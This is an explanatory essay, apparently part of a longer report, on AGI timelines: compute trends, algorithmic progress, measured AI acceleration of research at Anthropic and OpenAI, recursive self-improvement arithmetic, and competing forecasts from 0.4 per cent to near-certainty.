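They also tried a version in which progress depends on researchers as well as compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6 times a year, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small because the growth in staff is modest. If compute growth fell from 4 times a year to 2 while AI made the effective research workforce grow 10 times a year, the same equation would have time horizons growing about 12 per cent faster than before the slowdown.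 This isn't a forecast, since researchers may not be able to replace experiments as easily as the equation allows, but it shows that the seven-year delay could disappear if AI took over much of AI research.

Past progress also suggests that compute is not the only cause of improvement. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability. The best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year.

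### From a compute trend to a date

A forecaster who wants to turn a trend in compute into a date for AGI also has to know how much compute AGI needs, which nobody knows. The table shows how long training compute would take to grow by different amounts at three of Epoch AI's rates: the recent growth of training compute, the growth of chip sales, and the improvement in chips for a fixed budget.

| Increase needed | At 5× a year | At 2.5× a year | At 1.49× a year |
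|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | 6 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 7.5 years | 17 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 8.6 years | 15 years | 35 years |

If AGI needs only ten times as much compute as today's largest models, a slowdown would hardly matter, because labs could get there with data centres already under construction. If it needs a million times as much, the left-hand column is out of reach unless AI first makes the world much richer, and the wait could last decades. The evidence on chips and construction strongly supports fast growth until about 2028. After that, compute will probably grow more slowly, at a rate that depends on what AI has earned by then and what investors and governments decide. No date in the table is guaranteed, and better algorithms could bring any of them forward by reducing the compute that AGI requires.

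## Better algorithms and AI that does AI research

If computing power stopped growing, developers could still improve AI by finding methods that need less of it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate of the rate of this progress in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. They estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

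Over roughly the same period, the compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Halving the compute needed every eight months is equivalent to a 2.83-fold gain a year, so effective compute, which counts both, grew about 11.6-fold a year. If compute had stopped growing but methods had kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still have grown 2.83-fold a year, which is 42 per cent of the actual pace on a logarithmic scale. Under that condition, a freeze on chips would slow AI progress but not come close to stopping it.

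That calculation treats better methods and more compute as independent. Recent experiments suggest that they are not.

### What each invention was worth

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They measured each one by its compute-equivalent gain. A new method has a gain of 5 if it matches an old method's performance with one-fifth of the compute.

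The researchers first ran ablation experiments, replacing one part of a small modern language model at a time with an older version and measuring how much extra compute the model then needed. Newer ways of representing each word's position in a sentence brought small gains. Different schedules for adjusting the size of each training step made almost no difference. Better optimisers, the rules for changing a model's parameters during training, helped more but still less than doubled efficiency.

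The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results gives a total of 21.7, but when Gundlach and colleagues made all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9. They then added published estimates for three things they had not tested:

- better training data, worth about 3 times
- mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word, worth about 2 times
- better ways of splitting text into tokens, worth about 1.6 times

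The total came to about 76, roughly 290 times too small to explain the estimate of Ho and colleagues.

### Why the same invention is worth more to a large lab

Most of the missing gain seems to come from inventions whose value depends on how much compute the developer has. The main example is the change from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) to transformers. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, can look back directly at any earlier word in the passage.

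Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. As compute grows, a language model's error falls towards a minimum that no model can beat, because text is never fully predictable. The error above that minimum, E, roughly follows a power law:

E = a × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, a is a constant, and α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the error. Transformers had a higher α than LSTMs, so their advantage grows with scale.

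Suppose α is 0.1 for a transformer and 0.07 for an LSTM. To halve the error E, the transformer needs 2^(1/0.1), or about 1,000 times as much compute, while the LSTM needs 2^(1/0.07), or about 20,000 times as much. The transformer's advantage in compute therefore becomes about 20 times larger each time the error is halved.

In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew as the error fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2017 compute budgets gives a gap of about 77 times, and at 2023 budgets the estimated gain in compute efficiency from replacing LSTMs with early transformers is about 352 times. The gap likely grows because a larger model can learn more from distant words, which an LSTM has to compress into its memory.

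The other invention whose benefit grew with scale was a better way to divide compute between model size and the amount of data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The error in the earlier advice was small at the scales Kaplan's team had tested but grew at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it had made training 3.7 times as efficient by 2023. They assume that developers had been following the earlier advice.

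The remaining inventions contribute a further factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain from 2012 to 2023 to about 3,360 times. The two inventions that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of this gain, measured logarithmically. By contrast, modern transformers benefited from extra compute at almost the same rate as versions without the improvements made since 2017.

The main weakness of this estimate is how far it extrapolates. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. A small error in the LSTM's α would change the 352-fold figure a lot, and few researchers have tried to find the best way to train large LSTMs. But Ho and colleagues had independently estimated a 60-fold gain from the switch to transformers, close to the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found for 2017.

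### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

Published rates of algorithmic progress range from zero to more than thirtyfold a year, largely because researchers compare different things. Some measure the cost of training a model, and others measure the cost of running it.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that between April 2024 and October 2025, the price of running the best-value models to achieve a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Prices fell partly because of cheaper chips and competition. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room for a large mark-up. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices, they estimated that better algorithms improved efficiency by a factor of about 3 a year.

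In an older estimate for image recognition, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built in 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years.

| Source | What got cheaper | What the comparison holds fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training | A standard modern transformer as the reference | None |
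| Gundlach and colleagues | Training | An LSTM as the reference, with the same new models | 1.6× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Training | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training | An LSTM as the reference, with all inventions from 2012 to 2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training | How well a model predicts text | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running | Test score, without the effects of competition and chip prices | 3× |
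| Gundlach and colleagues | Running | Test score only | 5–10× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running | The highest range of scores on a science test | 31× |

The top two rows describe the same models, from a hypothetical lab that trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute each time but never changes the design. Each model is about twice as efficient as a standard transformer, and this advantage never grows. The advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year, only because the lab is using more compute. Someone who chose the LSTM as the reference would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress, even though the lab had developed no new algorithms.

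Part of the gap between the figures of 2.8 and 2.1 comes from the time spans used. At eight months per halving, a 22,000-fold gain takes about nine and a half years, but Gundlach and colleagues spread their total over eleven, which lowers the rate to about 2.5 times a year. The remaining difference could come from better data or from many small inventions that nobody tested. Ho and colleagues may also have overestimated the gain from better methods. Whitfill argued in 2025 that models with more compute also tended to have more efficient designs, which makes the two effects hard to separate, and that correcting for this could cut the estimate about tenfold.

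The 31-fold figure is a poor guide to future progress because it applies only to the best models, whose prices fall fastest soon after they appear. Prices at the lowest scores on the same test fell only 1.7-fold a year.

### What would be left if compute stopped growing

If the value of an invention depends on scale, part of the measured algorithmic progress would stop when compute stopped growing. Transformers would keep their advantage over LSTMs, but it would no longer grow. Further progress would have to come from new inventions, and Gundlach and colleagues found only two large ones in eleven years. The trend of halving every eight months may therefore be smooth largely because compute has grown steadily.

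Large labs would still have an advantage in a freeze. An invention as good as the transformer would be equivalent to hundreds of times more compute for a lab that already had 2023's largest machines, even if it never bought another chip. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount of compute, all the algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 might be equivalent to only 20 times more compute. Hardware improved by more than that, about 32 times, in ten years of Moore's Law.

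Such an invention would also be harder to find without more compute. If a method excels only in large tests, researchers have to run large tests to notice it. Some methods might even do worse at small scale, and researchers would probably discard them.

If algorithmic progress depends on compute, a limit on chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of compute. Gundlach and colleagues draw this conclusion about regulation and about shortages of energy and chips. It would weaken a common argument that nobody could prevent AGI, which is that better algorithms would defeat any limit on chips because governments cannot count ideas the way they count data centres.

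But their study ends in 2023 and covers only the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Since then, developers have moved to reasoning models, a large new invention that arrived only a few years after the last one. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the change improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute would, though the models cost more to run. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from April 2026, found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of ability, and that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models.

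### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

A freeze on chips would matter less if AI could search for better algorithms itself. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff looked at results from unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI agents, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

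METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. METR was very uncertain about it and said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main calculation uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of ability. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR said this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because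 Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Newer internal models raised Anthropic's previously published figure from 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process Good described.)

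METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. However, METR thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two more of METR's reservations. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

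Employees gave much higher figures, with some estimating in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had given them little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic had also reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher achieved. His inference depends on the assumption that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with him.

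Outsiders cannot check much of METR's case. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said that the company's public report understated the acceleration, and found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

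### What AI agents can and cannot do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimated that the company's agents, working without help, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates varied widely with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

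These rates depend on which tasks researchers gave the agents as well as on what the agents could do. The rates understate progress if researchers assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at.

Use of the agents has grown even faster than their success rates. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 a day. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months and, in answer to a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff.

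Most of the ideas still came from people. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's specialists in safety and in the later stages of training credited people with every core idea in their parts of the GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models. Some who worked on the initial stage of training had developed ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Staff thought they were still better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, though one doubted this would last.

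More research activity has not produced an equally large jump in ability. By OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17 per cent more than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14, which starts in late 2024, and far less than the doubling METR found at Anthropic. Part of the difference may come from the starting date, because METR's comparison period includes several months before the first reasoning models, when progress was slower. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also notes that having busier researchers does not prove that science is moving faster.

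### When progress would feed on itself

Doubling the speed of research makes every later advance arrive sooner, but progress doesn't necessarily keep accelerating. It does so only if each gain in AI's research ability speeds up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next gain. This condition is a version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis, applied to research rather than to intelligence in general.

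Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Let A be the level of its algorithms. Each time A doubles, the AI gets through 2ˢ times as much research in a month, but the next doubling takes 2^β times as much research. The growth rate of A is then:

growth rate = k × A^(s − β)

Here k is a constant. If s is greater than β, progress accelerates. If they are equal, A grows exponentially at a steady rate. If s is smaller, growth slows.

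The table covers ten doublings of A, which multiply it by about 1,000. In every row, the first doubling takes a year, and each later doubling needs twice as much research as the one before.

| Research speed after each doubling of A | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times as fast | 5 months | 6.8 years |
| 2 times as fast | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.6 times as fast | 7.5 years | 33 years |

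Small differences in how much AI speeds up research therefore have large effects on when progress arrives. Falling research productivity in other industries suggests that β is above zero, but this alone does not prevent acceleration, because s could be larger.

Public evidence does not show whether AI's contribution to AI research is larger than the growing difficulty of finding improvements. METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It was not confident in this result, and said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times with new information. Anthropic's supply of chips also changed while METR was measuring. A lab can speed up for a year because AI and growing compute together more than offset the difficulty of the next improvement,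 and still slow down if compute stops growing.

The work AI cannot yet do also limits how much AI can speed up research. If agents made 80 per cent of a project instantaneous and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole project would go only five times as fast. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI named this as a possible constraint in its September report and added that compute could become a more important constraint as others ease.

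### Can AI researchers make do with fewer experiments?

Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would need chips for their experiments. If a lab has enough compute for 100 large training experiments a month and its staff already have 500 promising ideas, more ideas will not help much. In the compute model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, extra researchers make no difference unless they get more compute for experiments.

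That assumption is probably too strict, because better researchers can learn more from the same experiments. If an AI learned twice as much from each experiment as the lab's staff do, it would learn as much from 100 experiments as they do from 200. If the amount it learned per experiment then doubled every year, that would help as much as doubling the lab's compute for experiments every year. This couldn't continue indefinitely on a fixed set of problems, since at some point the AI would be choosing the best possible experiment every time. After that, only more compute or experiments that need less compute would help.

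Experiments cost less when researchers can use a small model in place of a large one. The history of the transformer suggests that this works worst for the most valuable inventions, because their full advantage appears only in large models. An AI that could predict large-scale results from small tests would remove much of this obstacle, but there is little public evidence on whether current models can do so.

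AI agents that do research also use chips, so with a fixed number of chips, every agent a lab runs leaves less compute for experiments and for training the next model. Better algorithms ease this constraint. If models became three times as efficient to run each year, the same chips could support three times as many agents of the same ability each year. But developers have tended to use such gains to run larger models that reason for longer. In data collected by Gundlach and colleagues, the price of achieving a given score on a test fell steeply, while the cost of running the whole test stayed flat or rose.

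A freeze on compute would therefore probably slow AI progress a great deal at first, because large experiments would become scarce. Whether progress later recovered would depend on how far AI could replace experiments with better judgement. Forecasters who expect AI to do this easily can predict AGI within a few years even if chip supplies stop growing. Those who expect experiments to remain necessary have to allow for delays in building chip factories and power plants.

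## Forecasts from under 1 per cent to near-certainty

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, ran an essay contest that asked how likely it was that someone would develop AGI by 2043. Its judges had given answers from about 10 to 45 per cent. One entry put the chance at 0.4 per cent, while a draft of another put it above 95 per cent. Both entrants had much the same evidence about chips, brains and language models. They differed mainly over what counts as AGI and how many separate conditions must be met to develop it.

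### Ten steps to 0.4 per cent

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) reaches its estimate by splitting the forecast into ten steps and giving each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have succeeded. Both authors worked in AI, Ari Allyn-Feuer as a director of AI products at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders as a research engineer at OpenAI.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
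|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| People find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry builds cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
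| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising people to slow down | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The contest's definition covered only AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean machines already doing such work on a large scale for $25 an hour, including the cost of robot bodies and a share of the cost of training. They call this "transformative AGI". An AI as intelligent as a person that wrote best-selling books and advised governments would not qualify if it cost too much to run, nor would AI that could cheaply do half of all valuable work. AGI in the usual sense, which has to match people only at cognitive tasks, could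 therefore arrive in 2030 without contradicting their forecast.

The lowest probability, 16 per cent for cheap running costs, depends heavily on how much computation a brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. They think computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and they expect hardware to improve at most 100-fold within 15 years, so better software would have to make up the rest. Other forecasters often put the brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is 100,000 to a million times lower. One H100 chip, which rents for a few dollars an hour, already does about that many. Anyone who accepts the lower figure will consider this step far more likely, but neuroscientists have not settled which figure is more accurate.

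### Are the steps correlated?

Multiplying ten probabilities below 1 gives a small result on almost any subject, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask whether their own framework is a trick. The result can be too low if a forecaster overlooks other routes to the same outcome, or doesn't allow for success at one step making success at the next more likely. They suggest that the forecaster Nate Silver made the second mistake in 2015, when he gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had imagined six hurdles and given Trump a 50 per cent chance at each. But a candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably a strong one, so the chance of clearing the sixth is higher than 50 per cent.

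The same mistake could make a large difference to a forecast of AGI. Suppose that AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, each of five technical steps has a 90 per cent chance of success. If it is hard, each has a 10 per cent chance. Averaged over both possibilities, every step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the five averages gives 3 per cent. The correct answer is almost ten times higher:

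(0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) ÷ 2 ≈ 30 per cent

A forecaster can still get this answer by multiplying, but only by raising the probability after each success, because each success is further evidence that AGI is easy. The correct sequence is 50, 82, 89, 90 and 90 per cent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they did adjust for earlier successes. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than today's. They also assumed it would face more risk of war and regulation, so some correlations lower the result. To further defend the framework, they applied it to 2100 and got 41 per cent, mainly because the technical steps become much easier with more time.

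The result for 2100 shows that the method can produce a large number, but not that the probabilities for 2043 are right. Those depend on a judgement that AI will do little to speed up its own development until it is already cheap and general. To support this, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, yet British output per person never grew by more than 1 per cent a year in the 1700s. They also argue that research was short of money rather than clever people. If they are wrong, AI that has passed the first two steps would help with the next three, and the probabilities for those three steps are too low.

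### Changing the numbers

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own estimates. Each row of this table keeps the changes in the rows above it:

| Change | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Treat the algorithms and fast learning as certain | 1.7% |
| Raise the chance of cheap running costs from 16 to 80 per cent | 8.3% |
| Drop the requirement for robots | 14% |
| Raise the chance of enough chips and power from 46 to 90 per cent | 27% |
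| Treat all the technical steps as certain | 38% |

Even then, regulation, war and the other derailments keep the chance well below one half. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated those risks assuming that transformative AGI, if it came by 2043, would come near the end of the period. They advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to lower these estimates substantially. Halving all five would raise the chance from 38 to 64 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, a forecaster would need to give the ten steps an average probability of 99.5 per cent.

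The two software steps are the ones most outdated by events since 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited GPT-4's weakness at planning, reflecting and searching as reasons for doubt, but reasoning models now do all three much better. Progress is less clear on another weakness they named, learning continuously from experience. They were also unsure whether AI would drive as well and as cheaply as people by 2043. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo tripled its weekly rides in 2025 and began driverless operations in several new cities.

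"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" predicted that growth in spending on chips would slow, since nobody would spend $1 trillion on one model by 2030. That limit may well hold, but spending has grown faster than the paper predicted. Capital expenditure at five large cloud companies rose from $241 billion in 2024 to more than $400 billion in 2025, according to Understanding AI, and it has kept rising. The paper also took Anthropic's valuation of about $4 billion in early 2023 as a sign that informed investors did not expect transformative AGI by 2043. By early 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue alone was more than twice that valuation.

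The steps on robots, regulation and war are unresolved. The 0.4 per cent estimate now looks much too low, even on its own definition, but it would still be remarkable if machines could do nearly all physical and mental work for $25 an hour by 2043.

### How another entrant reached 95 per cent

The draft that gave AGI more than a 95 per cent chance by 2043 treated the problem as one main obstacle rather than ten. It relied on the argument from evolution, and added that small changes to a design might bring large gains, because people differ widely in ability despite having nearly the same brains and similar amounts of experience. Once researchers find the brain's basic algorithms, it argued, running them on far more power than a brain uses should be comparatively easy.

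The entrant was worried mainly about a catastrophe caused by a very capable system, and hourly costs hardly matter for that. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also note that an AI that needs to do something dangerous only once can be extremely expensive, but they chose to forecast AI that does ordinary work in bulk. Their probability and the entrant's are therefore partly answers to different questions.

The definition does not explain the whole gap, though. The argument from evolution gives little reason to choose 2043 over 2083, and the draft contains no estimate of how long it would take to find the algorithms. Without such an estimate, 95 per cent is far too high.

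### Using the brain to set a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a more systematic attempt to use the human brain to forecast when advanced AI would arrive. Her "biological anchors" report estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain. It then projected how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, how quickly chips would get cheaper and how much developers would spend. The forecast date is when developers can first afford the computation required.

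The result depends on which biological process the training has to match. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second does about 10²⁴ over 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Repeating all the computation in the evolution of animals with nervous systems would take about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra spread her probability across this range and reached a median of 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040.

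Developers have since exceeded the bottom of the range. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the lifetime figure, without becoming AGI, so one lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2025.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), forecasts based on the brain's estimated computing power have a surprisingly good record. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used this method to predict AGI in the late 2020s, when such dates seemed wildly early. But Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict AGI by 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Tom Davidson's later model, which added the effect of AI on AI research, at first gave 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

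### A forecast that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, relies on trends in AI's abilities instead of comparisons with the brain. Its model, published in December 2025, tracks several milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** AI that can replace the entire coding staff of an AGI project.
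- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI that can do all AI research, which makes human researchers obsolete.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Superintelligence:** AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model starts from METR's time horizons. Forecasters guess the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model estimates how much effective compute it would take to reach it. The model then projects the growth of compute and research staff, and how much AI speeds up the work. After AI has automated coding, progress depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. If AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, progress keeps accelerating. The group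 runs many simulations with different values for each quantity. Some values come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

The group had become well known in April 2025 with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. Many readers nevertheless took the title as a firm prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

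The most likely year and the median can be far apart because a forecast can be too early by many more years than it can be too late. In December 2025 Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50 per cent chance by mid-2032 and a 90 per cent chance by 2085. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that newspapers later exaggerated how far the group's views had moved by comparing its old most likely year with its new median.

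Its views had moved, however. The December model expected coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did. New evidence accounted for less of this change than better modelling did, because the group decided it had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The medians for TED-AI have also changed repeatedly:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
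|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In April 2026 the group moved its dates about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80 per cent success rate, from three years to one. At the faster doubling rate, that cut alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

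In August the group added a forecast based on how much AI speeds up coding. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers now, and U the factor that an Automated Coder would provide. If the gain over working without AI, u − 1, doubles every d months, the wait is:

d × log₂[(U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo put u at 2, U at 20 and d at 5 months, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. If engineers were only 1.2 times as fast, the wait would be 33 months. If the gain took 10 months to double, it would be 42 months. The forecast therefore depends less on the estimate of engineers' current speed than on the estimate of the growth rate, which is harder to measure.

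### The jump in November 2026

The group then changed its forecast again in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution was equivalent to a 1.7-fold acceleration. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

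They tried several methods, which gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, and an error in that company's data would affect several of them at once. Lifland and colleagues also could not work out why their earlier model had been so wrong, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the revised one.

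The new estimate puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Yet in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the story's measurable predictions were coming true at only about 65 per cent of the forecast pace. They raised that figure to 75 per cent in July. The grading combined many measures, while the November figure concerns the speed of research at one company, so progress could be behind the story on most measures but ahead on the one that matters most for further acceleration.

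Others have moved in the same direction, but less far. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, though he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. A year earlier, forecasters had been far more cautious. In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress was. Even assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the median probability was 20.5 per cent among experts and 18 per cent among superforecasters.

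A more basic criticism is that no such model deserves much trust. A physicist who writes as titotal objected in 2025 that the group's earlier model lacked a strong conceptual justification and had not been tested well against existing data. Titotal declined to offer an alternative, arguing that precise yearly forecasts only make people overconfident. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group replied that it had never asked people to trust the model completely and that it also used other evidence. That is a fair defence of building models, but the swings in forecasts since then support titotal's advice to make plans that would work under very different timelines.

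### The case for decades

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded Mechanize, argues that AI's economic effects are a better guide than its test scores. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with a 30 per cent chance that this happens within 10 years.

He estimated that AI doing all the world's remote work would earn about $20 trillion a year. American workers earn roughly $7.4 trillion a year from jobs that people can do from home. He multiplied this by four to cover the whole world, which gives about $30 trillion, then reduced the result because other countries have fewer such jobs. If the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia kept growing at its past rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

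Erdil expects growth to slow well before then. Internet companies doubled their revenue every year in the 1990s, but after the dotcom boom their growth slowed tenfold. His preferred forecast has Nvidia's growth rate falling by about 30 per cent with each doubling of revenue. Suppose that revenue has to double seven times and that the first doubling takes a year. The total wait depends on how sharply growth slows:

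| Fall in growth rate after each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 10 per cent | 10 years |
| 20 per cent | 15 years |
| 30 per cent | 26 years |

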